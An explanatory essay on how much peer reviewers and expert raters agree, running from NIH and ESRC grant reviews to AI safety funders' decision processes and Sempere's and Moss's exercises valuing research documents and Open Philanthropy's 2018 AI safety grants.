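NIH spends more than 80 per cent of its budget on peer-reviewed research grants, according to Pier (2017), but rarely lets outsiders see individual reviewers' scores. Pier, Brauer and colleagues therefore built their own panels for *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018). They took 25 real cancer research applications, all of which NIH had funded either at the first attempt or after revision, and changed the names of everyone involved. An NIH review officer helped them recruit experienced scientists for four panels, which reviewed applications from the same pool.

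Pier (2016) describes three panels of about twelve reviewers that met in person and a fourth, of about eight, that met by video. Each reviewer had six applications, two as primary reviewer, two as secondary and two as tertiary. The 2018 analysis used only 83 ratings from 43 reviewers, or about two each, so nobody scored all 25 applications. Each application had three or four ratings, given before any discussion.

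The estimated intraclass correlation was zero, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.14, so two scores for the same application were no more alike than two scores for different applications. An earlier analysis of the panels found slightly more agreement. Carnes and Pier's slides *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (2017) report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.084 for individual reviewers. By convention, even tentative conclusions require an alpha of 0.67.

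Pier and colleagues also counted the strengths and weaknesses in the written critiques, and found that reviewers of the same application did not agree on these either. According to UW–Madison, the team's university, each reviewer fairly consistently gave worse scores when they listed more weaknesses. But reviewers converted weaknesses into scores at different rates. One reviewer might give a 2 after listing five weaknesses, and another a 5.

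If the second kind of disagreement were level noise, a funder could remove it by adjusting for each reviewer's general harshness or generosity. Two ratings per reviewer are too few to test this. The Norwegian data of Hesselberg and colleagues are large enough, and there the adjustment reduces the average disagreement by only about 1.5 per cent. The calculation compares reviewers only with others who read the same application, so it would miss a panel that was harsh as a whole. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer's conversion rate changes from one proposal to the next, which would make the disagreement pattern or occasion noise and much harder to correct.

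### Were the applications too similar to tell apart?

Erosheva and colleagues wrote their paper largely in reply to some writers who had cited the result of zero as evidence that grant review is completely arbitrary. Their main objection is range restriction, since all 25 applications had been good enough to win funding. Besides the NIH data, they analysed 72 applications to a programme reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences, with three reviewers each. The reliability of a single reviewer was 0.37 across all 72 applications and fell to zero when they dropped roughly the worst quarter.

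They also point out a quirk of the statistics. The usual method estimates item variance as

(variation between applications − variation within applications) / reviewers per application

where the first term comes from the applications' average scores and the second from the spread of scores around each average. If the first happens to be smaller than the second, the estimate would be negative, and the software reports zero. Erosheva and colleagues give an example with 55 applications, three reviewers each, an item variance of 0.015 and a noise variance of 0.386. The true reliability is then 0.04, which is tiny but not zero. About one sample in three would nevertheless produce an estimate of exactly zero.

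Both objections are sound, but a rough calculation suggests that they explain the result only if range restriction was severe. Suppose that one reviewer's reliability across all NIH applications is 0.34, and that NIH funds the top 18 per cent. If it chose them by the average of three reviews, which has a reliability of 0.61, about half of the original item variance would remain among the winners. For new reviewers of those winners, the expected reliability is

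(0.34 × 0.52) / (0.34 × 0.52 + 0.66) = 0.21

In a study with 25 applications and 83 ratings, a reliability estimate of zero would then occur about one time in 25. If NIH had instead picked the winners perfectly, only a fifth of the item variance would remain. The expected reliability would then be 0.10, and an estimate of zero would occur about one time in five.

The more of the result we attribute to range restriction, the better the original NIH panels must have been at choosing applications. The calculation assumes bell curves, which real scores do not follow closely, and it ignores that some applications were funded only after revision. Reliability among funded applications seems to be about 0.1, which fits the alpha of 0.084. This does not show that NIH reviewers would fail to tell a strong application from a weak one.

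The two-stage competition is a real example of a shortlist, because the funder invited only the best third of applicants to the second stage. The reliability of the overall rating was 0.54 in the first stage and 0.25 in the second. The criteria also changed, so the narrower range of applicants may not account for the whole drop.

### Near the funding line

A funder's hardest choices are between applications that are all fairly strong. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes two analyses of the same set of about 130,000 NIH grants. In the first, grants with a review score one standard deviation worse than the average winner led to 15 per cent fewer citations and 14 per cent fewer follow-up patents. In the second, nearly all of this predictive power came from the top 2 per cent of scores. For grants in the top 20 per cent as a whole, the scores distinguished more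 successful from less successful grants with an accuracy (AUC) of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. NIH's funding cutoff usually falls between the top 10 and the top 20 per cent.

Even reviewers' success at the very top may be only apparent, since famous scientists may receive both better scores and more citations because they are famous. The article calls this possibility the Matthew effect.

Reviewers appear to agree much more about weak proposals than about strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application fell above or below a hypothetical funding line for 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications, but for only 33 to 35 per cent of the top-scoring ones. As with rejections at NeurIPS, much of this contrast probably arises because most applications fall below the line. The reviewers'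 scores actually differed by more points on the poor applications. A disagreement over whether a proposal is fair or deficient need not affect the funding decision, but one over whether it is excellent or good may determine the outcome.

In that study, pairs of reviewers with more expertise differed slightly more in their scores. Hesselberg and colleagues found about 15 per cent more disagreement among specialists than among general panel members, though they had predicted less. Specialists may see more to argue about, or funders may send them the more difficult applications. In-depth reviews had about 6 per cent less disagreement, so time spent on an application may matter more than knowledge of its field. Funders should therefore not assume that a panel of leading AI safety researchers would be more consistent than a panel of careful generalists.

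### Fifteen thousand reviews of British social science

Experimental panels award no money, and reviewers may take more care when a real grant depends on them. *Are peer-reviews of grant proposals reliable?* (Jerrim and de Vries, 2020) analysed 15,047 actual reviews of 4,144 proposals to the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), Britain's largest funder of social science. Reviewers graded each proposal from 1 (poor) to 6 (outstanding), considering its originality, methods, value for money and likely impact.

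At the ESRC, the correlation between two reviewers' grades of the same proposal was about 0.2, and the intraclass correlation was 0.17. Agreement was lower than at NIH, even though the ESRC's proposals covered a full range of quality apart from some initial screening. With a reliability of 0.17, the correlation between a single review and a proposal's true merit can be at most 0.41. For proposals with four reviews, the combined grade had a reliability of 0.44, close to the Spearman-Brown prediction.

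Applicants had nominated some of the reviewers. Of these nominated reviewers, 59 per cent gave the top grade of 6, compared with 17 per cent of the independent ones, and their grades had almost no correlation with the independent grades (0.07). The ESRC's panels do not appear to have discounted the nominated reviewers' grades. A proposal with a nominated reviewer was just as likely to be funded as one with the same grades and no nominated reviewer. Among proposals that independent reviewers rated equally, a 6 from a nominated reviewer raised the chance of funding from about 20 to about 40 per cent.

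Jerrim and de Vries also used the nominated reviewers to estimate how much one bad review reduces a proposal's chance of funding. Proposals with a bad review may be worse than those without one, so a simple comparison of the two would exaggerate the effect. They used proposals with a strong review from a nominated reviewer as the comparison group, because nominated reviewers almost always approve, whatever the proposal's quality. All the proposals they compared had two strong independent reviews. The ESRC funded 54 per cent of those whose third review was a strong one from a nominated reviewer, and 27 per cent of those whose third review was a weak one from an independent reviewer.

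The comparison is clever but imperfect, because the proposals in the second group had received a weak additional review, while those in the first had received no additional review. The bias is probably small, since one weak review is poor evidence of what other reviewers would think. Part of the effect arises because, under its own rules, the ESRC usually rejects proposals with an average grade below 4.5 before a panel discusses them. Grades of 5, 5 and 3 average 4.33, so a single "satisfactory" is normally enough to reject a proposal that two reviewers called excellent.

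The nearest equivalent in grant review to the NeurIPS experiments is a much older study, published by Cole, Cole and Simpson in 1981. As Jerrim and de Vries describe it, the study sent 150 US National Science Foundation applications to a second set of reviewers and found that about a quarter of the decisions would have changed. Random decisions would have changed half. That gives a kappa of (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.5. This is better than the figure of about a third at NeurIPS, but many applicants' success still depends on who reviews their work.

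### Projects that divide reviewers

If one sceptical reviewer can block a proposal, funders will tend to choose projects that nobody dislikes. Critics have long suspected that this disadvantages unusual ideas, which rarely please everyone. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) tested whether scientists want funders to choose this way.

Carson and colleagues recruited active biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants and asked them to act as the official who picks projects after review. Participants saw four projects at a time, each with a real but anonymised abstract, thirty review scores, and the average and spread of those scores. They then ranked the four for funding. Carson and colleagues had made up the scores and assigned them at random, so the spread was unrelated to a project's real merit. If the researchers had shared NIH's approach, only the average would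 have affected their rankings.

The participants preferred projects that divided the reviewers. On the NIH scale, reversed so that 9 is best, they would accept an average score 0.1 points lower for each increase of 1 in the variance. For example, a project that every reviewer gives a 6 has the same average as one that half give an 8 and half a 4. The second has a variance of 4, so the typical participant would treat its average as 6.4. This preference is modest, and participants would still choose a project with a clearly better average.

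The preference for projects that divided reviewers was stronger among researchers whose own work was close to the projects. When a separate group had to cut projects from a portfolio they had already chosen, they tended to drop the ones that divided reviewers, but a larger budget did not lead them to add noticeably more of those projects. Carson and colleagues then applied the preferences to four sets of scores, including those of Pier and colleagues. On average, rewarding variance as the full sample did would have changed 5 per cent of funding decisions, and rewarding it as the researchers closest to each field did would have changed 10 per cent.

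Such a rule can be defended when projects differ enormously in value. Suppose each extra point on a scale means ten times as much benefit, and one project receives a 4 and a 1 while another receives two 3s. The second has the higher average score, 3 against 2.5. But a funder who thinks the two reviewers of each project equally likely to be right should expect a benefit of (10,000 + 10)/2, or 5,005 units, from the first and only 1,000 from the second. Averaging the scores reverses this ranking because it treats the step from 3 to 4 as the same size as the step from 1 to 2. In work on existential risk, a few projects may well be worth more than all the others together.

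The argument for funding divisive projects is weaker if the enthusiastic 4 is a mistake. When a single review has a reliability of 0.2 or 0.3, an enthusiastic score stands out mostly because of noise, and a funder who seeks out disagreement will often fund projects because of a reviewer's error. The low score also matters more if the reviewer meant "harmful" and not merely "useless", because the project's expected value could then be negative.

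The preferences that Carson and colleagues measured don't show that divisive projects turn out better. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* tested whether reviewers' disagreement was linked to later citations among 227 funded biomedical applications, but this can answer only part of the question because all 227 had won on their average scores. The test leaves out the divisive proposals that averaging hurts most, because they were among the more than 1,800 that the funder rejected and so produced no research to cite.

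### How AI safety funders combine judgments

Funders of AI safety research differ in whether they average their advisers' opinions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and other donors, has deliberately avoided doing so. In outline, its "S-process" works as follows:

1. Several recommenders read the applications. For each applicant, every recommender draws a curve showing how valuable the next dollar would be at each level of funding. The curves generally slope downwards, because an organisation needs its first dollars most.
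2. Software gives each recommender an imaginary budget and spends it in small steps. Each step goes to the applicant with the highest remaining value on that recommender's curves, taking into account what the others have already allocated.
3. The recommenders look at the results, discuss the applicants and revise their curves.
4. The donors draw similar curves for the recommenders themselves, to settle how much money should follow each one's judgment, and then make the final decisions.

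The effect is easiest to see with invented numbers. Two recommenders value three applicants, and each has enough money to fund one of them in full:

| | Applicant X | Applicant Y | Applicant Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender A | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Recommender B | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Average | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

A funder who averaged the values would support Y first. Under the S-process, recommender A's money goes to X and recommender B's goes to Z, while Y, whom both like moderately, receives nothing. The process is designed this way to support work that at least one recommender is excited about.

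Because each recommender has a separate budget, level noise doesn't affect the grants. If A multiplied every value by ten, A's money would still go to X. Pattern noise does affect them. If someone who thinks like B replaced A, X would lose all its funding. A second panel might therefore produce quite a different list of grants even if the process worked as intended. In this simple version, a recommender who believes that X would make the world more dangerous can withhold money and argue against the grant, but cannot cancel A's support.

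The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many grants to individual researchers, has worked more like a conventional panel. One fund manager investigates an application and makes a case to the others. Participating managers then vote on a scale from −5 to +5, and the average has to clear a threshold. Negative votes let managers indicate that they think a project would do harm, but they also give a strong objector a lot of influence. A project with votes of 5, 5 and −4 averages 2, so it would rank below one with three lukewarm votes of 3. Because the managers vote after reading a colleague's investigation, their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among people who had each investigated independently.

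Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a much larger funder. Six researchers later put their own values on nine of the AI safety grants it made in 2018. In 2023, Open Philanthropy also ran an essay contest, with a panel of judges and a fixed set of prizes, for arguments that might change its views on when transformative AI will arrive and how likely a catastrophe is. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports that 135 entries competed for what became six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000.

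The judges rated how useful an essay was to the debate, which differs from rating how much a piece of research reduces risk. They sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. Schukraft concedes that other judges could reasonably have picked other winners, and warns researchers not to assume that the funder thinks the winning topics are the most promising.

The announcement includes no individual scores, but the conference results give an idea of how much a second panel's choices might have differed. The average scores of the two NeurIPS committees in 2021 correlated at 0.586. If two panels of essay judges had agreed that well, and each had chosen the best 6 of 135 entries, they would have shared about two winners.

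## Six researchers compare the value of fifteen research documents

Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which builds tools for estimation and forecasting, asked six researchers to put relative values on fifteen documents. His method let them say that one document was worth a thousand times as much as another, which the rating scales of conferences and government funders don't allow. Sempere (2022) describes the exercise in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

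Sempere hoped to create a common unit of research value. If the six roughly agreed, their average could serve as a best guess at the true value. Forecasters could then predict how much the group would value a new project, and funders could pay for it accordingly. The group's opinions already mattered because its members would, by Sempere's estimate, together grant several million dollars.

The documents were deliberately varied. They ranged from a forum comment about setting up a charity and a stub of a wiki article to Claude Shannon's 1948 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which founded information theory. The rest, which fell in between, were forum posts, academic papers and two famous books, Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is about the dangers of AI. The six researchers rated each document's "value", and each decided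 what that meant. Nobody asked them how much each document lowered existential risk.

### From comparisons to a scale

An app showed each researcher two documents at a time and asked how many times as valuable one was as the other. Fifteen documents make 105 possible pairs, but the app chose pairs by merge sort, a standard sorting procedure that needs far fewer comparisons. Jaime Sevilla, one of the six, compared 37 pairs. Merge sort also prevented researchers from ranking A above B, B above C and C above A, however uncertain they felt, though the sizes of their ratios could still conflict.

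To get a single scale, Sempere gave one document, a paper called *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, a value of 1. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim for it.) Several chains of comparisons may lead from another document to this one. In Sempere's example, one chain makes document B 3 × 2 × 10 = 60 times as valuable as the reference, another makes it 5 × 4 = 20 times as valuable, and a direct comparison gives 25. The combined estimate is the geometric mean:

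(60 × 20 × 25)^(1/3) ≈ 31

The geometric mean suits ratios because an answer ten times too high and another ten times too low cancel out. The method uses only chains that move steadily up or down the researcher's own ranking. Some documents have many more such chains than others, according to the documentation in Sempere (2022), *Utility Tools*. One weakness is that a chain of three guesses contains three errors but gets as much weight as one direct answer, and a single bad guess can appear in many chains.

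### Similar rankings, very different values

The six rankings were fairly similar. One exception was a forum question by Linch Zhang about rules of thumb for estimating probabilities, which Zhang thought quite valuable and Misha Yagudin thought nearly worthless. Zhang may not have been favoring his own work, since he rated another of his posts lower than most of the group did.

The values varied much more. Fin Moorhouse judged the most valuable document to be worth about 126,000 (10^5.1) times as much as the least valuable. For Gavin Leech, the ratio was about four trillion (10^12.6). The average range was 7.6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

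Leech defended a gap of eleven orders of magnitude between the wiki stub and *Superintelligence* in the comments under Sempere's post. He argued that the stub had 100,000 times fewer readers, concerned an issue over 1,000 times less important and contained 1,000 times fewer new points, and these factors multiply to 10^11. One commenter, Hauke Hillebrandt, cited an essay arguing that many charities differ by at most a factor of 10 to 100, which makes the full range of twelve orders seem implausible. The comparison isn't quite fair to Leech, because charities are usually compared per dollar, and a book takes years to write while a stub takes minutes. A funder would divide each document's value by its cost, which would narrow the range.

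The researchers also contradicted themselves. Yagudin judged document M twice as valuable as L, L 100 times as valuable as K, and K twice as valuable as J. M should then be 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as valuable as J, but Yagudin put the ratio at 33 when comparing the two directly. Sevilla judged Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* 33 times as valuable as the Goodhart paper, and *Reversals in Psychology*, a list of psychological findings that failed to hold up, 1.5 times as valuable as Bostrom's paper. The list should then be about 50 times as valuable as the Goodhart paper, but Sevilla's direct comparison gave 2. Sevilla wrote the same reason all three times, that the more valuable document had reached more people, so a change in what Sevilla meant by value doesn't obviously explain the inconsistency.

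Sempere had expected better, and concluded that even respected researchers' estimates are likely to be very noisy. He considered whether averaging them might be "garbage in, garbage out".

### Moss's reanalysis

Seven months later the statistician Jonas Moss went back to the same answers and came away much more cheerful. Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, treats each answer as a true ratio multiplied by an error:

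stated ratio = (value of A / value of B) × error

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(stated ratio) = log(value of A) − log(value of B) + log(error)

This is an ordinary linear regression with the logged values as the unknowns. It finds the fifteen values that best fit all of a rater's answers, and the typical size of the leftover errors measures how inconsistent the rater is. "True" here means the rater's own underlying opinion, which may be wrong.

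Yagudin's four answers show how the two methods differ. Three of them form a chain that puts M at 400 times the value of J, while the direct answer puts it at 33 times. Sempere's approach gives the chain and the direct answer equal weight, so the estimate is √(400 × 33), or about 115. A regression on those four answers alone gives the direct answer three times the weight of the chain, because each of the chain's three answers has its own error, and the estimate is about 62.

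On the natural log scale, the typical error was between 0.86 and 0.93 for four of the raters, 1.04 for Moorhouse and 2.22 for Leech. An error of 0.87 is a factor of e^0.87, or 2.4. So when Yagudin said that one document was worth ten times another, an answer of 4 or 24 times would have fit Yagudin's other answers about as well.

That is less alarming than the clash between 400 and 33, but the two are compatible, because the clash involves four answers and modest errors in each can combine into a large discrepancy. If the errors are independent, the typical discrepancy is 0.87 × √4 = 1.74, which is a factor of 5.7. If they are also normally distributed, about one such loop in seven would show a discrepancy of twelvefold or more.

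Sempere called Leech generally consistent, but Moss's method gave him by far the worst score. Both assessments have some basis. Many of Leech's answers fit together perfectly. He put Bostrom's paper at 10 times the value of the Goodhart paper, the Global Priorities Institute's research agenda at 10 times Bostrom's paper, and the agenda at exactly 100 times the Goodhart paper. But a few answers were far out of line with the rest. In one case, two documents differed in value by a factor of 10 by one route through his comparisons and 50,000 by another. When Moss dropped four of Leech's 36 or so answers, his error fell to 0.87, similar to everyone else's, though dropping the worst answers would lower any rater's error.

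These outliers also affect the range of Leech's scale. In Moss's fit, Leech's values run from about −12 to 8 in natural logs, a little under nine orders of magnitude, compared with Sempere's figure of 12.6. This range, the most striking number in the exercise, seems to depend quite heavily on how one combines the answers.

According to Sempere, Leech took particular care to be consistent. Moss advises against this. A rater who remembers earlier answers and calculates the next one from them adds no new information and makes the ratings look less noisy than they are. Moss would rather have raters judge each pair afresh and use statistics to reconcile the answers afterward. On that view, Leech's exact tens and hundreds are weaker evidence of a settled opinion than Sevilla's messier numbers.

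All these errors come from a single sitting. Nobody repeated the exercise a month later, so the figures probably understate occasion noise.

### How a concordance of 0.70 fits with tenfold disagreements

To measure agreement between raters, Moss used Lin's concordance coefficient on the logged values. For two raters it is

concordance = 2 × covariance / (variance of A + variance of B + (mean of A − mean of B)²)

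The concordance equals 1 only if the two raters give identical values. If one rater's logged values are all twice the other's, the two rank the documents identically, but their concordance is at most 0.8.

The coefficient was 0.70 across all six raters, and Moss was "impressed by the level of agreement". It ranged from 0.40 (Moorhouse and Leech) to 0.91 (Leech and Yagudin) for pairs of raters. Moorhouse agreed least with the others, with no value above 0.60. His narrow scale may be part of the reason, since the coefficient is lower when raters' scores differ in spread.

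For comparison, one reviewer's reliability was about 0.3 at NeurIPS and NIH, and 0.17 at Britain's ESRC. Taken at face value, 0.70 would make these six people far more reliable than professional reviewers, after an hour or two on fifteen documents. Their raw answers give a different impression. Leech and Sevilla had a concordance of 0.72, slightly above the group's. Here are nine pairs that both of them compared directly, with the value of the first document divided by the value of the second:

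| Pair | Leech | Sevilla | Leech and Sevilla differ by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon's paper / *Superintelligence* | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Global Priorities Institute agenda / *Thinking, Fast and Slow* | 100 | 1/20 | 2,000 |
| Global Priorities Institute agenda / Bostrom's paper | 10 | 1/10 | 100 |
| Global Priorities Institute agenda / Goodhart paper | 100 | 1.1 | 90 |
| Global Priorities Institute agenda / critique of motivated reasoning in EA | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
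| Bostrom's paper / Goodhart paper | 10 | 33 | 3.3 |
| Goodhart paper / brief evaluations of EA organisations | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Critique of motivated reasoning in EA / brief evaluations of EA organisations | 10 | 1/2 | 20 |
| Model of when a movement should spend its money / *Reversals in Psychology* | 10 | 1/10 | 100 |

The median difference is a factor of 90, and in four of the nine pairs they disagree about which document is better. (In the last row Leech is marking down his own work, as he compiled *Reversals in Psychology*.)

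The coefficient can be high in spite of this because the differences between documents were enormous. Everyone put information theory far above a forum comment about lawyers. By a rough calculation, two raters' values for the same document would still differ by more than a factor of ten about half the time. If fifteen values span 7.6 orders of magnitude and follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about two orders, so the variance is 4. If the concordance is treated as an intraclass correlation, 70 per cent of that variance, or 2.8, is common to the raters, and 1.2 is specific to each one. The difference between two raters' values for the same document then has a standard deviation of √2.4, or 1.55 orders.

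This is range restriction in reverse. Suppose the same raters had to judge a shortlist of serious papers whose values had a standard deviation of only half an order of magnitude. With the same noise, the coefficient would be

0.25 / (0.25 + 1.2) = 0.17

which is as low as the ESRC's. The noise might shrink too, since people may find similar documents easier to compare. But merge sort mostly pairs documents that are close in the ranking, and the table gives little sign that Leech and Sevilla found those easy.

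So Sempere and Moss hardly disagree about the data. Sempere wanted a common unit for measuring the value of research, which is of little use if two people's estimates of relative value differ by a factor of 90. Moss asked whether the raters' scales were similar, given how widely the documents differed, and they were. A funder choosing among decent proposals is in a situation closer to Sempere's.

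The figure of 0.70 also depends on the arbitrary choice of the Goodhart paper as the reference document. Every rater's value for that paper is 1 by definition, so a rater who thinks unusually well of it will have lower values for the other fourteen documents. The coefficient counts this as disagreement about those fourteen. A different reference document would have given a different figure, possibly a higher one.

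Moss also combined the six raters' judgments into one set of values. The 95 per cent interval for Shannon's paper ran from 44 to 10,740 times the value of the Goodhart paper. Despite this wide range, Moss doubted that the model represented the uncertainty correctly.

### What the raters were valuing

Some participants told Sempere that they were confused about what "value" meant. It could mean total value (everything that followed from a document), counterfactual value (which leaves out whatever would have happened anyway), or Shapley value (which divides the credit among everyone who contributed). The choice matters a great deal for Shannon's paper. Its total value is vast, but if someone else would have worked out information theory a few years later, its counterfactual value is only the value of having the theory those few years earlier. Moss suspects that some raters took this into account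 and others did not.

Sevilla's written reasons suggest that one person's standard can change from pair to pair. Sevilla often rated a document higher for its "wider reach", but at other times because it contained more insight, was harder to replace, or had taught Sevilla more personally. Comparing the Goodhart paper with the Global Priorities Institute's agenda, Sevilla weighed progress on a problem against the power to attract talent, gave the agenda a slight edge, and added "Overall Im confused."

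Zhang made a deeper objection in a comment on Sempere's post. Most of a document's impact, on this view, depends on whether some very specific chain of events occurs. A report might change one funder's decision, or a blog post might bring a few particular people into the field. Zhang claimed to have very little intuition about such things without thinking deeply about each document, and nobody had time for that. (Zhang also conceded that this might just be an excuse for some poor rankings.)

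Suppose a report does 1 unit of good through ordinary readers and has a 1 per cent chance of redirecting a large grant, which would do 10,000 units of good. Its expected value is 1 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 101 units. A rater who overlooks the possible effect on the grant will underestimate the report's value by a factor of about 100, even if the rest of their reasoning is sound.

A document can also have harmful effects. Zhang suggested, as one example, that the early arrival of Shannon's theory might have made more dangerous kinds of AI more or less likely. The app accepted only positive ratios, so a rater who thought a document had done net harm could not record that.

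If Zhang is right, the agreement that Moss found may not show that the raters knew which documents did the most good. People who cannot trace the rare paths have to judge by something else, perhaps fame and length, which are easy to see. An outsider who knew only that the list contained a founding paper of information theory, two bestsellers, some forum posts and a comment could probably reproduce much of the ranking.

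The six researchers are a small and unusual sample, since they all come from one movement and some rated their own posts. Each spent between one and two hours on the exercise, and Sempere thinks they would have been more consistent with more time. Only two or three of the fifteen documents deal with the risks of AI, but the follow-up exercise, Sempere (2022), *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, dealt only with work on those risks.

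## Six researchers put values on nine AI safety grants

In September 2022 Sempere reported on the follow-up exercise, which came much closer to the question of existential risk. Six researchers looked back at nine grants that Open Philanthropy made in 2018 to reduce the dangers of AI, and estimated how much good each had done compared with the others. These were all the grants of this kind above $10,000 in the funder's database:

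| Recipient and purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley: AI safety research | $1,145,000 |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship: support for PhD students | $1,135,000 |
| Ought: general support | $525,000 |
| University of Oxford: research on the global politics of AI | $429,770 |
| Wilson Center: AI policy seminars | $400,000 |
| Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov: scholarships | $159,000 |
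| Machine Intelligence Research Institute: AI safety retraining | $150,000 |
| AI Impacts: general support | $100,000 |
| Stanford University: machine learning security research | $100,000 |

Sempere picked friends and colleagues whose judgment he trusted and who already knew something about AI safety and Open Philanthropy's grants. Four of the six, Leech, Yagudin, Sevilla and Ozzie Gooen, had also valued the fifteen documents. The other two were Daniel Filan and a researcher who prefers to remain anonymous.

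Everyone received a briefing on the grants that included some of Sempere's own opinions. Some participants found these useful, while others said they paid them little attention and went to the linked sources. Sempere was not very worried that his opinions might have anchored people's estimates, because he thought anchoring does no harm if the result is accurate. Eli Lifland replied in the comments that this was not reassuring, because Sempere would naturally think his own opinions were accurate. The briefing also makes agreement harder to measure, because people who read the same opinion may simply repeat it.

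### What the researchers had to estimate

The researchers estimated the relative counterfactual value of each grant after the fact. They had four years of results to go on, which a funder choosing among proposals would not have. Sevilla, for instance, gave the Wilson Center's seminars a lower value partly because they seemed to have stopped.

Sempere asked about the value of the grants, not of the projects they paid for. A project can succeed while its grant achieves little, if someone else would have funded the same work. Open Philanthropy picked its seven fellows from more than 180 applicants, partly for academic excellence, and students that good might well have found other support. Sevilla thought the fellows had produced relevant research but that the grant was less counterfactual than some others. Two researchers who agree about the fellows' work could therefore still disagree about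 the grant if they guessed differently about what the fellows would have done without it.

The exercise had five stages, which took each person two to three hours in all:

1. The researchers compared pairs of grants in the app from Sempere's document exercise. This time they answered with 90 per cent intervals, such as "1 to 10" times as valuable.
2. They filled in a tree of estimates. They compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, and each reference grant with one year of work by Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. At the top of the tree was the percentage by which such a year reduces existential risk. One participant put that at 0.03 per cent.
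3. They looked at the results of both methods and gave a first best guess.
4. They discussed the grants for an hour, concentrating on those they disagreed about.
5. They gave a revised guess by dividing roughly 100 units of value among the nine grants.

### The same researcher, two methods

Five researchers used both the app and the tree, so there were 45 cases in which one person valued the same grant twice. In 19 of them (42 per cent), the person's two 90 per cent intervals did not overlap. Sempere was "very surprised". The two methods together took 20 to 40 minutes, so nobody had time to learn anything new about the grants.

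Of the 45 pairs of estimates, 26 overlapped, so Sempere's summary that they "did not tend to overlap" is a little too harsh. But the 19 that did not are still far too many. If both intervals in a pair were well-calibrated 90 per cent measurements of a single opinion, with independent errors, they would fail to overlap between 2 and 10 per cent of the time, depending on how similar their widths were. At most four or five of the 45 pairs would then not overlap.

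One researcher gave intervals that did not overlap for six of the nine grants, and another did so for only one, though the second may just have been vaguer, since wide intervals overlap easily. Four of the five researchers gave non-overlapping intervals for the Stanford grant. Sevilla ranked that grant last, and a large mismatch in ratios may be harmless for a grant worth next to nothing, because the difference between a thousandth and a hundredth of the total value would hardly change a decision. The mismatch is harder to dismiss for the Oxford grant, because two of the five researchers gave it non-overlapping intervals and at least one researcher thought it was worth more than all the others combined.

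Some of the mismatch probably comes from the software. Sempere used a geometric mean to combine the app's many chains of comparisons. A geometric mean does not work when some values are negative, and some were, because some researchers thought a grant might have done harm. He says this "wrought havoc" on the combined distributions. So the 42 per cent is an upper estimate of how much the researchers themselves wavered.

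The researchers' answers were inconsistent, though, even within one method and before any software processed them. Sevilla judged the fellowship 10 to 20 times as valuable as the grant to AI Impacts, and the Oxford grant 20 to 50 times as valuable as the fellowship. Multiplying the low ends of those ranges makes the Oxford grant at least 200 times as valuable as the one to AI Impacts. When asked to compare those two grants directly, Sevilla said 20 to 100 times.

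This is occasion noise, as described in the first section, and it limits how closely people can agree. If one researcher's answers change this much with the form of the question, another researcher cannot match both sets of answers.

### What an interval meant

Another explanation for some of the confusion is that the researchers did not all mean the same thing by an interval. Sempere doesn't remember making clear whether they should estimate a grant's actual value or its expected value, the average over all possible outcomes. One commenter gave the example of a research direction with an 80 per cent chance of being misguided and useless and a 20 per cent chance of being relevant. A rater could either multiply its value if relevant by 0.2 or draw a wide distribution with most of its weight near zero.

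Suppose a research direction has a 20% chance of being right, and the research is worth 10 units if it is and nothing if it isn't. One rater might multiply the two numbers and give a narrow interval around 2, while another with the same beliefs might give 0 to 10. Sempere said that both are legitimate and that the choice depends on what one wants to know. That is true, but a study of agreement needs all raters to make the same choice. He thought the intervals were too narrow overall, since many spanned only a factor of ten, and suspected that the ambiguity about what the intervals should represent was part of the reason.

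It can even change which grant ranks first. Sevilla compared the Oxford grant with the scholarships for Cohen and Krasheninnikov and judged the scholarships 0.01 to 10 times as valuable. The app treated this interval as a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The distribution has a median of 0.32 and gives a 70 per cent chance that the Oxford grant was more valuable. But its mean is 2.9, because the small chance of a very high ratio pulls it up. The app used the mean, so it ranked the scholarships first.

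The problem grows when the software multiplies many such intervals together. In one run on Sevilla's answers, the scholarships' value had a 90 per cent interval from about 8 to 330,000 but a mean of 1.5 million, far above the top of the interval. One participant later recalled being "very surprised" by the aggregate results and thought others had been too.

The commenter who raised the 80 per cent example would have preferred single numbers, because distributions made the exercise harder to carry out and to read. Moss also doubted that asking for distributions was worth the effort, since a rater's uncertainty already shows up as inconsistency between comparisons. Sempere argued that distributions can reveal disagreements that single numbers hide, and that they let a funder calculate what further research into a grant would be worth. Both advantages depend on raters understanding the distributions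 they give.

### One grant with most of the value

After seeing the results of both methods, the researchers gave first guesses, which Sempere scaled to add up to 100. Researcher 4 gave the Oxford grant 71 per cent of the value of all nine grants. The scholarships came second with 21.2 per cent.

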